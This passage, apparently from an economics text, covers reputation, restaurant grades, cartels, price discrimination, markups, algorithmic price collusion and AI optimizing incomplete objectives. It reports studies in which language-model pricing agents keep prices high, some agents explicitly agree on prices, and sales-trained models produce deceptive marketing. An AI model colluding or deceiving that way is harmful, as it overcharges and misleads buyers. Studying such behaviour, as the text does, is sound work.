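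Reputation can work without proof, as long as customers eventually notice. In the original bread market, bakeries make an average of $2.50 a loaf. Suppose one switches to poor flour, and its customers find out after a month and leave for good. For each loaf it used to sell daily, the bakery gained $30 over that month, but losing the customers costs it $2.50 a day, so its losses exceed the gain after another 12 days. But if customers take five years to find out and the owner plans to sell the bakery in four, reputation restrains him only if the next owner can tell that he switched. A private equity fund that plans to sell a nursing home may be in a similar position.

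Brands help because one bad purchase can cost a company many later sales. Akerlof observes that American chain restaurants are often on highways between cities, where customers are rarely local and recognize only the chain's name. An article in *Choices* reports that chain restaurants in Los Angeles had better hygiene than others even before customers could see inspection results. Franchised restaurants were less clean than those the chains owned. A franchisee who cuts back on cleaning keeps the savings, while the whole chain shares the damage to its name.

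Reputation is harder to reconcile with perfect competition, because a price-taking bakery makes no profit on its last loaf and so loses nothing if that customer leaves. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that customers may need to pay more than it costs to make a good product, so that the seller has something to lose by cheating. Akerlof had already warned that institutions such as brands and licensing bodies are too large to fit the competitive model's assumption of small traders, and that they can concentrate power with harmful results.

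### Restaurant grades

In theory, sellers may disclose quality voluntarily. If restaurants can post a trustworthy hygiene grade for free, the cleanest one will do so. Customers will then think less of those that post nothing, which gives the next cleanest a reason to post its grade, and so on until only the dirtiest has no grade posted. Lecture notes from MIT describe this result, the full disclosure principle, as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle.

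Real restaurants don't behave quite like this. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, which let restaurants choose whether to have their grades posted online. Only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post it, perhaps because not posting was a sign of confidence.

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles County. Two months later the county began giving restaurants a grade card after each inspection, and many of its cities soon required restaurants to put the card in the window. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* uses inspection results and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Hygiene scores rose by about 5 percent after the cards were introduced.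 Revenue hadn't depended on hygiene before the cards, but with them an A brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B.

Jin and Leslie also reported that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. This became the best-known result, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, attributed the fall to the waning of a salmonella outbreak in Southern California. The outbreak was the largest in the state's history. It peaked in 1994, and cases were already declining when the grade cards were introduced. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same fall in illness.

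In a reply, Jin and Leslie defended their comparison with the rest of the state, but agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall elsewhere in Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene beyond the county. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) found this implausible because the fall was just as large across all ten counties of Southern California and appeared within the first three months, before inspectors could have visited most restaurants in Los Angeles. The main source of the outbreak appeared to be a single egg ranch, and the state had since tightened its rules for egg producers.

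The critics seem right that the 20 percent figure is unreliable, but the cards may still have affected health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues note that better research designs can't reliably detect even substantial effects, because a few outbreaks account for most hospitalizations. They did not re-examine the results on hygiene scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades still stands.

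Later evidence from New York City is more favorable but also inconclusive. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a study in which the city's salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state after it introduced letter grades. The city and the rest of the state may have differed in other ways over those years.

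Grades can also stop measuring quality once they affect revenue. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho found restaurant grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Restaurants want an A whether or not their kitchens are clean. Disclosure works best when inspectors measure something that matters, customers can act on it, and the people being graded can't influence the result.

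### Changing what people want

Warranties and grades help people get what they already want. Sellers also spend money to change what people want, and the first welfare theorem can't show whether this makes anyone better off, because it takes preferences as given.

Suppose the bakeries' trade association runs a campaign that makes every loaf seem worth $2 more to its buyer. Demand rises to 14 − Q, and the market settles at six thousand loaves and a price of $8. Profit rises from 12.5 to 18, and consumer surplus appears to rise by as much. But that compares bread valued by the old tastes with bread valued by the new ones. In 1978 Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman proposed using the same tastes for both sides of the comparison, first the old tastes and then the new ones. Leaving out the cost of the campaign:

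| Tastes used | Consumer surplus without and with the campaign | Total surplus without and with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 12.5 and 6 | 25 and 24 |
| New | 22.5 and 18 | 35 and 36 |

Buyers lose whether we judge by their old tastes or their new ones, because the campaign raises the price of bread they would have bought anyway. If the campaign costs $1,500 a day, the bakeries still gain $4,000, but total surplus falls by either standard. If it costs $500, total surplus falls by the old tastes and rises by the new ones, so we have to decide which to trust. We have good reason to trust the new tastes if the campaign accurately told people that bread is more nutritious than they thought, and the old tastes if that message was false.

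John Kenneth Galbraith thought persuasion undermined the case for producing more consumer goods. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), he argued that rich societies increasingly create wants in the course of satisfying them, partly through advertising and partly because people want what their neighbors have. He called this the dependence effect. If making a product also creates the desire for it, he argued, satisfying that desire is a weak reason to make it. He thought rich countries should spend more on public goods such as schools and parks, which were advertised less.

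Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion didn't follow. He argued that hardly any of our wants beyond basic ones such as food and shelter would exist if we had never seen other people satisfy them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written any, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He also denied that a producer can determine what people want. Each producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its competitors and the rest of the culture.

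Hayek is right that a want can be worth satisfying even if a producer helped create it. This defeats the general argument, but it doesn't show that any particular campaign benefits the people it persuades. Someone who learns to love novels may be glad of it for life, but someone who starts smoking because of an advertisement may spend years trying to quit. To distinguish these cases, it helps to know whether people still endorse the want once they understand where it came from and how it affects them, which their purchases alone don't reveal.

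In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that people have weaknesses that sellers can exploit, and that competition makes it likely that somebody will. They compared this to supermarket checkouts, where an unusually short line doesn't last because shoppers look for the shortest one. Businesses look for unusual profits in the same way, so if there is an opportunity to profit from people's mistakes, some business will soon take it. Akerlof and Shiller's examples include Cinnabon, which sells large, very sweet cinnamon rolls in places such as airports and shopping malls, where the smell reaches people who hadn't planned to eat one.

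Judging people's choices by what they themselves would want on reflection avoids Hayek's objection, because this standard doesn't depend on where their wants came from. It also doesn't require sellers to intend harm. A company that tests a hundred slogans and keeps whichever sells most may end up with a misleading one, and language models trained to increase sales have similarly come to produce deceptive marketing.

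Critics object that if competition fills every opportunity for profit, it should also fill the opportunity to protect people from their weaknesses, and companies do sell diet food, savings plans and apps that block other apps. Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example shows one way protection can be unprofitable, but the result depends on how many customers are careless and how easily they could avoid the charge. So the argument about competition can't show by itself whether businesses that exploit weaknesses will do better in a given market than businesses that protect against them.

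Another objection is that Akerlof and Shiller collect examples without measuring how common the problem is. Many people who buy a cinnamon roll are happy with it afterwards, and sales records don't show which customers regret the purchase. Experiments can sometimes reveal regret, as when smartphone users chose to limit their own social media use, but such evidence covers only a few markets.

Critics also point out that voters and officials have the same weaknesses as shoppers. Akerlof and Shiller accept this and include political campaigns among their examples. A rule against a misleading sales method can still do a lot of good, but the case for it has to consider who will write the rule and who will try to persuade them.

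## Market power

A single bakery among a hundred gains nothing by baking less, because the other bakeries will serve its customers and the price will barely move. If all hundred bakeries agree to bake less, the price of every loaf they still sell goes up. Together they have market power, which means they can hold the price above marginal cost. They can then raise their profit at the buyers' expense, even if buyers know exactly what they are getting and nobody outside the sale is harmed.

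### The bread cartel

Suppose the town's bakeries form a cartel and choose their total output together. To sell one more loaf, they have to lower the price of all their bread, so the extra loaf adds less to revenue than its price. With demand at P = 12 − Q, revenue is 12Q − Q², and one more loaf adds 12 − 2Q. The cartel's profit is highest where this equals marginal cost:

12 − 2Q = 2 + Q, so 3Q = 10, Q = 3.33 and P = 8.67.

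In thousands of loaves and thousands of dollars a day:

| Sellers | Loaves | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing bakeries | 5 | $7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Cartel with one price | 3.33 | $8.67 | 16.67 | 5.56 | 22.22 |
| Cartel charging each buyer the most they would pay | 5 | $7 to $12 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

When the cartel charges everyone the same price, it gains $4,167 a day and buyers lose $6,944. The difference is the net value of the 1,667 loaves that nobody bakes any more. The next loaf would cost $5.33 to bake, and somebody would pay almost $8.67 for it.

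Members of a cartel are tempted to cheat. Each bakery's quota is 33 loaves a day, which earns it about $167. A bakery that secretly doubled its output would earn about $220. If the others noticed after a day and went back to competing for good, the cheat would gain $53 once and then lose $42 every day, so cheating would pay only for an owner who cared very little about the future. But the extra loaves would lower the price by only 3 cents, so the others might not notice. George Stigler argued in 1964 that the difficulty of detecting secret price cuts limits collusion. A few patient sellers who can see each other's prices can much more easily keep them high, even without discussing them.

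### Charging each buyer a different price

A cartel that knew the most each buyer would pay for each loaf could charge exactly that, which economists call perfect price discrimination. It would bake the efficient 5,000 loaves, since every sale above marginal cost would add to its profit, and it would keep the entire $25,000 surplus. The outcome would be Pareto efficient, but buyers would be no better off than if the town had no bread.

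Price discrimination can make a monopoly efficient without hurting buyers, contrary to the earlier view. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris showed this in earlier work, which they recount in *On the Alignment of Consumer Surplus and Total Surplus* (2025). Suppose a monopoly bakery makes cakes at $2 each. Sixty customers would pay $10 for a cake and forty would pay $6. If the bakery must charge everyone the same price, it charges $10, sells sixty cakes and makes a profit of $480. None of the customers gets any surplus, and the forty who would pay only $6 don't buy a cake.

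Now suppose the bakery can tell two groups of customers apart, but not the people within each group. One group contains forty customers of each kind, and the other contains the remaining twenty who would pay $10. In the mixed group the bakery makes $320 whether it sells forty cakes at $10 or eighty at $6, so it may as well charge $6. It charges the other group $10 and makes $160 there. Its profit is still $480, everybody gets a cake, and customers have a surplus of $160. No grouping could give them more, because the bakery can always ignore the groups and make $480 by charging everyone $10.

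The same grouping of customers then maximizes both consumer surplus and total surplus. Bergemann and colleagues extend this result to competing firms with different products and costs. If customers know what each product is worth to them, firms know their own costs, and no firm sells below cost, some way of dividing the market is efficient and gives consumers the most surplus they can get. Under that division, each firm earns only what it could guarantee itself if its rivals all sold at cost.

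Alignment can fail when customers don't know what they will like. Suppose one bakery makes rye bread and another makes wheat, each at a cost of $2 a loaf, and every customer values one kind at $10 and the other at $6. If everyone knows each customer's taste, the wheat bakery will go as low as $2 to win over a customer who prefers rye, so the rye bakery can charge her just under $6 and she gains about $4. If customers can't tell which bread they will prefer, either loaf is worth $8 to them on average, and competition pushes both prices down to $2. Customers then gain $6 on average, but half of them get the bread they like less, so total surplus falls from $8 a loaf to $6.

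These results show which outcomes are possible, but a firm that gathers its own data has no reason to choose the grouping that suits its customers. In the cake example, a bakery that could identify everyone in the mixed group would charge the keener customers $10 and take the $160 for itself. Whether price discrimination helps consumers therefore depends largely on who decides what information sellers may have about them.

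### A cartel that pollutes

Suppose again that oven smoke does $2 of harm to neighbors for every loaf. Competing bakeries produce 5,000 loaves a day, and total surplus is $25,000 before subtracting the harm and $15,000 after. The cartel produces 3,333 loaves, and total surplus is about $22,220 before subtracting the harm and $15,560 after. The cartel does better because its output is closer to the efficient level, which is now 4,000 loaves. With these demand and cost curves, the cartel yields more total surplus whenever the harm is more than about $1.67 a loaf.

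Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for efficiency fails, restoring another can make things worse. They called this general result the theory of the second best. Breaking up the polluting cartel, for example, would lower total surplus by $556 a day, even though bread buyers would gain $6,944.

The pollution tax that worked under competition also backfires here. A tax of $2 a loaf leads the cartel to cut output to 2,667 loaves, which reduces total surplus from $15,556 to $14,222 a day. James Buchanan warned in 1969 that taxing a polluting monopoly could have this effect. A regulator who knew enough could end the cartel and tax the smoke as well, which would raise total surplus to $16,000, but neither policy is sure to help on its own.

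### A small cut from the monopoly price

A firm with market power can help its customers a great deal at very little cost to itself. Starting from the cartel's price of $8.67:

| Price cut | Profit lost per day | Buyers' gain per day | Gain per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $0.15 | $33 | $220 |
| 10 cents | $15 | $338 | $23 |
| $1 | $1,500 | $3,833 | $2.60 |
| $1.67 (to the competitive price) | $4,167 | $6,944 | $1.70 |

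When the cartel cuts its price by 10 cents, it loses $333 on the loaves it was already selling, but earns $318 by selling a hundred more at about $3.18 above what they cost to bake. At the price that maximizes profit, these two effects cancel for a tiny change, so the cartel loses almost no profit. Buyers save 10 cents on every loaf they were already buying, so their gain is proportional to the cut.

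*What Do Shareholders Want?*, a paper in *Management Science*, uses this to argue that owners who care about consumers at all should want prices below the profit-maximizing level. Let λ be the profit a firm would give up to provide $1 of consumer surplus, and let η be the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by 1 percent. The firm's best price then satisfies

(price − marginal cost) / price = (1 − λ) / η

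When λ is zero, this is Lerner's rule for an ordinary monopoly, and when λ is one, price equals marginal cost. The paper estimates that a λ of 0.1 would lower a typical grocery chain's prices by 10 percent and its profit by about 1 percent, and that consumers would gain about 20 times what the chain lost.

This is a reply to part of Milton Friedman's case for leaving good works to the owners. Only the firm can lower its inflated price, and an owner who took the $15 from the bread cartel and gave it to charity would need a very effective charity to do $338 of good with it.

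Even selfish owners may want somewhat lower prices, since they are also customers. The highest-income tenth of Americans own about 71 percent of stock and account for about 22 percent of consumption. If they owned and bought a little of everything, a selfish member of this group would want a λ of 0.22/0.71, or about 0.31.

The paper also reports a 2023 survey that asked 436 Americans how they would vote as shareholders if lower prices cost the firm $1 million and benefited consumers by a larger or smaller amount. Only 7 percent always chose profit. The median person would give up 44 cents of profit for $1 of consumer surplus, and the median stock owner would give up 27 cents. With a λ of 0.44, the bread cartel would charge $8.09, losing $492 a day while buyers gained $2,074.

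The votes were hypothetical, and the median was only 8 to 10 cents in two less representative samples. Participants also expected a real shareholder vote to produce a λ of only about 0.02. The survey is stronger evidence that few people want firms to ignore consumers altogether than it is of how much profit people would give up. The argument about small price cuts doesn't depend on the survey.

### Pricing AI

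Several AI companies say they aim to benefit society as well as make money. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what such a company should charge. They assume one firm has a monopoly on an AI system that can do a given job at half the cost of a human worker, and repeat the calculation for 525 American occupations.

A firm that maximizes profit would charge about 32 percent above marginal cost at first. As workers moved to other jobs and stopped competing with the AI, the markup would rise to 50 percent. A firm willing to give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to the whole economy would set a markup of about 15 percent at first and 20 percent in the long run.

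A firm that also worried about workers losing income would have a reason to charge more, because expensive AI replaces fewer people. If it gave equal weight to the general benefit and to stable wages, it would start with a markup of 33 percent on AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 percent on AI that replaces highly paid ones. Protecting the poor makes little difference to the price, because low-paid workers often live with other earners. The average cashier, for example, lives in a household near the middle of the income distribution.

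Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded AI firm should usually price closer to marginal cost, and they argue against taxing AI to protect workers. A monopoly already restricts how much AI people use, so a tax would add a second restriction, as the smoke tax did to the bread cartel. In an earlier draft, they also considered AI that costs 20 percent as much as a worker. The firm would sell about ten times as much of it, and concern for workers would affect the price even less.

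The argument against a tax depends on the assumption of monopoly. When Lehr and Restrepo allow several AI firms to compete, prices fall toward marginal cost and the effects on workers become the main reason to depart from the market price. They also leave out catastrophic risks from AI, which could justify slower deployment however competitive the market is. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, one of the companies they discuss.

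### Markups in the United States

The harm from market power depends on how far above marginal cost firms really charge. Marginal cost rarely appears in a company's accounts, so economists have to infer it. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger used a formula that holds for any firm that keeps its costs as low as possible:

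price / marginal cost = (output elasticity of variable inputs) × (sales / spending on those inputs)

The elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more labor and materials. If it is 0.85 and the firm spends 70 cents of every dollar of sales on these inputs, its price is 0.85/0.70 = 1.21 times marginal cost. If that spending falls to 53 cents, its price is 1.60 times marginal cost.

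"The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications" (2020) estimates that the average markup of publicly traded American firms, weighted by sales, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed. Markups at the top rose steeply, and firms with high markups gained a larger share of sales.

Other economists dispute the size of the increase. James Traina pointed out that De Loecker and his coauthors counted only the direct cost of producing goods, while firms spend a growing share of their money on marketing and management. When he treated those costs as variable too, most of the increase disappeared. De Loecker and his coauthors replied that much of this spending is overhead, which doesn't rise with each unit sold. Both seem partly right, since the cost of a sales team varies with output more than the cost of a headquarters building does,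 but less than the cost of raw materials.

A deeper objection is that estimating the elasticity requires data on the quantity of goods sold, while most company accounts report only revenue. Steve Bond and colleagues showed in 2021 that using revenue in place of output makes the formula give a ratio of one for any profit-maximizing firm, whatever its true markup.

Hendrik Döpper and colleagues estimated markups from prices and quantities for more than a hundred categories of consumer products, instead of from company accounts. They estimated how buyers respond to prices, then worked out the markups that would maximize profit. They found that markups rose by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2019, mainly because costs fell and firms didn't pass on all of the saving. This finding makes it more likely that markups have risen, at least for household goods, but the method assumes that firms were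 maximizing profit.

A rising markup doesn't show that buyers are worse off than before. If the bread cartel's marginal cost fell by $2 a loaf, it would bake 4,000 loaves and charge $8 instead of $8.67. Its markup would rise from 63 to 100 percent, but consumer surplus would also rise, from $5,556 to $8,000 a day. Buyers would still be much worse off than under competition, because competing bakers would pass on more of the saving and charge $6.

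### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Sellers increasingly leave pricing to software, which can check rivals' prices constantly and respond at once. This makes it easier to detect and punish price cuts, which human cartels find hard to do.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would reach high prices without instructions to do so. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices that all sellers charged recently. After each round, the program updates one entry:

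new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. It starts with no information about the market and cannot communicate with its rival except through prices.

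In the main experiment, two such programs sold similar products in 1,000 separate simulated markets. Their prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price but well above the competitive one. In a representative case, they captured about 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. That share fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs can also overcharge by mistake. In earlier experiments by other researchers, programs with no memory of past prices raised prices even though they could not have punished a rival for cutting its price. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high level. The punishment made price cuts unprofitable, just as a threat to resume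 competition would in the bread cartel.

Learning usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 365,000 rounds would take a shop a thousand years, although the programs began raising prices much earlier. Rivals could also exploit the programs while they learned. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggesting that prices are high because the programs experiment too little, and that forcing them to explore more lowers prices toward the competitive level. If so, better programs might collude less. Buyers pay too much under either explanation, but the remedy would be different.

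### German gas stations

Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (first circulated in 2020 and published in 2024), studies its effects in this real market. No public record shows which stations bought the software, but German stations have to report every price change to the government, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, by different amounts, or faster after a rival's change.

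Gas stations that buy pricing software may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the study used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. In the study's 2020 version, adoption raised margins by about 9 percent at stations with a competitor nearby, but not at stations without one. Better demand forecasts should have helped both kinds of station, so the difference suggests that the software weakened competition.

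The clearest result came from areas with exactly two stations, where margins rose by about 28 percent when both stations adopted the software but didn't change when only one did. The increase began roughly a year after both had adopted it, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

The researchers may have misclassified some stations in the German study, since they inferred adoption of the software from the stations' behavior. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have also shown that fast pricing programs can raise prices without a cartel. If a shop knows that its rival will match any price cut within minutes, it has little to gain from cutting. The German study is fairly strong evidence that the software raised prices where all rivals used it, but weaker evidence of how it did so.

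### Language models that set prices

Large language models don't need long training in each market to reach high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two of them in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They instructed each model in plain language to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or price wars or revealing that the competitor was also a computer. In each round, a model received both sellers' prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. Prices settled well above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

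Small changes in the model's instructions had large effects. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to monopoly levels. A company could write such an instruction without thinking of collusion, and a regulator reading it would probably see nothing wrong.

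Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war, which often appeared in the models' written reasoning, affected prices. They rewound a run, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run, and let the model continue. It then set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the original experiments.

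Two identical sellers in a simulated market are an easy case for collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. Patient agents had instructions to maximize profit over a long period, and short-sighted ones over a short period:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
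| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these findings match the logic of the bread cartel. A short-sighted seller cares little about future punishment, one with poor data can't tell when a rival has cheated, and a larger group is harder to keep in agreement. The difference in model size was an exception. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one tended to follow, which kept prices high.

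Keppo and colleagues are right that collusion should be harder when sellers use different pricing agents, but it is unclear how varied the agents in real markets will be. Many companies may rent theirs from the same few AI developers and tell them all to maximize long-run profit. Fish and colleagues also found that high prices persisted in a test where sellers used different agents. In simulated vending businesses where agents could message each other, some explicitly agreed on prices. The size of the effect outside simulations is unknown because language models haven't been setting prices long enough to provide much public data.

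### What the law forbids

American antitrust law mainly targets agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and a cartel whose members agree on a price clearly violates it. But a firm may lawfully charge a high price, or follow its rivals' prices if it decides to independently. Two companies whose separate pricing programs learned to avoid undercutting each other would probably not have broken this law.

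RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that landlords gave it private data on their rents and leases and that it used this data to recommend prices to their competitors. The case was easier to bring because rivals shared information through one company. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using rent-setting software adjusted rents faster when demand changed, which filled more apartments in bad times. They also estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment.

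In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement with no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage's software would stop using competitors' private data to set rents, and the company could train its models on such data only once it was at least a year old. RealPage would also have to remove features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor. Landlords had separately agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle tenants' claims.

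Keppo and colleagues see support for this approach in their finding that unequal data cut the price increase from 22 percent to 7 percent. The support is indirect, because one seller in their experiment had less data than the other, whereas the settlement takes private data away from all of RealPage's customers. Their agents also colluded using rivals' past prices, which anyone can see in many markets.

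Competitors do not violate federal antitrust law merely by using the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same software, because the plaintiffs no longer alleged that the hotels shared confidential information through it or had agreed to follow its recommendations.

California and New York have gone further. A California law in force since January 1, 2026 covers any pricing method, in any industry, that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It prohibits using such a method as part of a conspiracy or pressuring others to adopt the prices the method recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs' complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company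 from $1 million to $6 million.

New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to housing. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends prices to them. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech by banning recommendations even when they rest on public data. Another New York law, on price discrimination, has since November 2025 required most businesses to tell customers when an algorithm sets their price using their personal data, but businesses may still charge that price.

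Neither California's nor New York's law clearly covers two sellers whose own pricing agents independently learn to keep prices high. California's law still applies only to conspiracy or coercion, and New York's rent law applies only to software that coordinates several landlords. Prosecutors expect companies to understand the tools they use. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But even a company that understood its model could find that its most profitable lawful strategy was to let the model keep prices high.

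Another approach is to change the market so that cutting prices is profitable again. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied online marketplaces where sellers use Q-learning programs to set prices, and found that showing buyers the sellers who cut their prices can make collusion harder to sustain. Nobody has to prove an agreement for this to work, but the marketplace's operator has to want lower prices, and an operator that earns a percentage of every sale may not.

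## What happens when an AI system maximizes profit more effectively

Suppose every bakery in the town lets an AI system choose its recipes and suppliers, with the single instruction to maximize profit. The systems look for ways to take $1 off the cost of a loaf. Some savings are genuine, such as an oven that wastes less heat. Others are hidden cuts, like the switch to poor flour, which make each loaf worth $3 less to buyers without their noticing. The bakeries still take the price of bread as given. As an illustration, in thousands of dollars a day:

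| $1 savings found | Price | Profit | Consumer surplus if savings are genuine | Consumer surplus if savings are hidden cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | $6.50 | 15.125 | 15.125 | −1.375 |
| 2 | $6 | 18 | 18 | −18 |

The price, the number of loaves sold and the profit are the same for either kind of saving, so they can't show which kind the systems have found. Two genuine savings raise total surplus from 25 to 36, while two hidden cuts reduce it to zero because buyers lose as much as the bakeries earn. A more effective optimizer finds more savings, which helps buyers if the savings are genuine and hurts them if they are hidden cuts.

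If the town's bakers have only ever found genuine savings, profit and consumer surplus have always risen together. That record is weak evidence about cuts nobody has tried. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, a measure can be correlated with a goal even though maximizing the measure doesn't maximize the goal. This problem is often called Goodhart's law. Whether stronger optimization makes things worse depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

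### An objective that leaves things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when optimizing an incomplete objective hurts the people who set it. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. A state s lists the level of every attribute, and U(s) is people's welfare in that state. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises whenever any attribute rises, so C works like spending against a fixed budget. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

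The designer gives an AI system a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The system then gradually changes the world until its proxy score is as high as possible. The objective doesn't reward it for either damaging or protecting the other attributes.

One example is a system that recommends content to users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement quality.

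Suppose the service starts by showing posts in chronological order, with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. As the system optimizes:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Welfare rises at first because revenue and quality start so low that they can increase a lot with only a small loss in other attributes. Once revenue and quality pass 5, welfare falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that welfare ended up below its starting level whichever pair of attributes the designers chose.

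Theorem 1 of their paper is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose the system stopped with well-being above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would free part of the budget, which the system could spend on revenue. That would raise its proxy score, so it would not have stopped.

An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a disaster. Choose any level of welfare u, however low. Optimization eventually pushes welfare to u or below if two conditions hold:

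- The feasible states with welfare of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because each extra unit of revenue then adds less to welfare or takes more from other attributes.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with the set of feasible states whose welfare is at least u. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the system can score higher still by lowering an attribute the proxy omits and raising one it includes. The highest-scoring feasible states must therefore have welfare below u, however the system searches for them.

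In the recommender example, welfare falls only from 16 to 14.1, because an attribute below zero has a positive square and so uses up the budget again. Harm can be unlimited only if making something worse always frees resources, no matter how bad it already is.

### Visible quality in a market

These theorems depend heavily on the assumption about C, which implies that once the system has used the whole budget, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Until then, it can raise revenue without lowering any other attribute, as a bakery does when it finds a genuine saving. But in the model, the system has no reason to stop when raising revenue further means lowering other attributes.

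Buyers pay more for quality they can see, so a system that maximizes profit has a reason to use good flour even though its objective doesn't include quality. Profit depends on quality through the price, unlike the proxy in the model, which doesn't depend on omitted attributes at all.

The model therefore fits a profit-maximizing firm only for things that the firm's revenue and costs don't reflect, such as smoke that harms neighbors or defects that buyers never discover. A human manager might turn down a fuel that saved one cent a loaf and doubled the smoke, but a system that counted only profit would use it, because even a small saving raises profit. It would also cut hidden quality until buyers began to notice, because the price wouldn't fall before then.

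### Objectives that are nearly right

Profit often reflects quality, but imperfectly, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out that case. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar criticism from a reviewer named Neth, that an objective can depend on every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Cross and colleagues ask how close an objective has to be to people's values before strong optimization is safe.

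Their simplest model has a finite number of possible states, each with a value between 0 and 1. In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the setting worth 0 makes two trains crash. The system's objective is correct for the other three settings but assigns the crash a value of 1, so optimizing that objective makes the trains crash.

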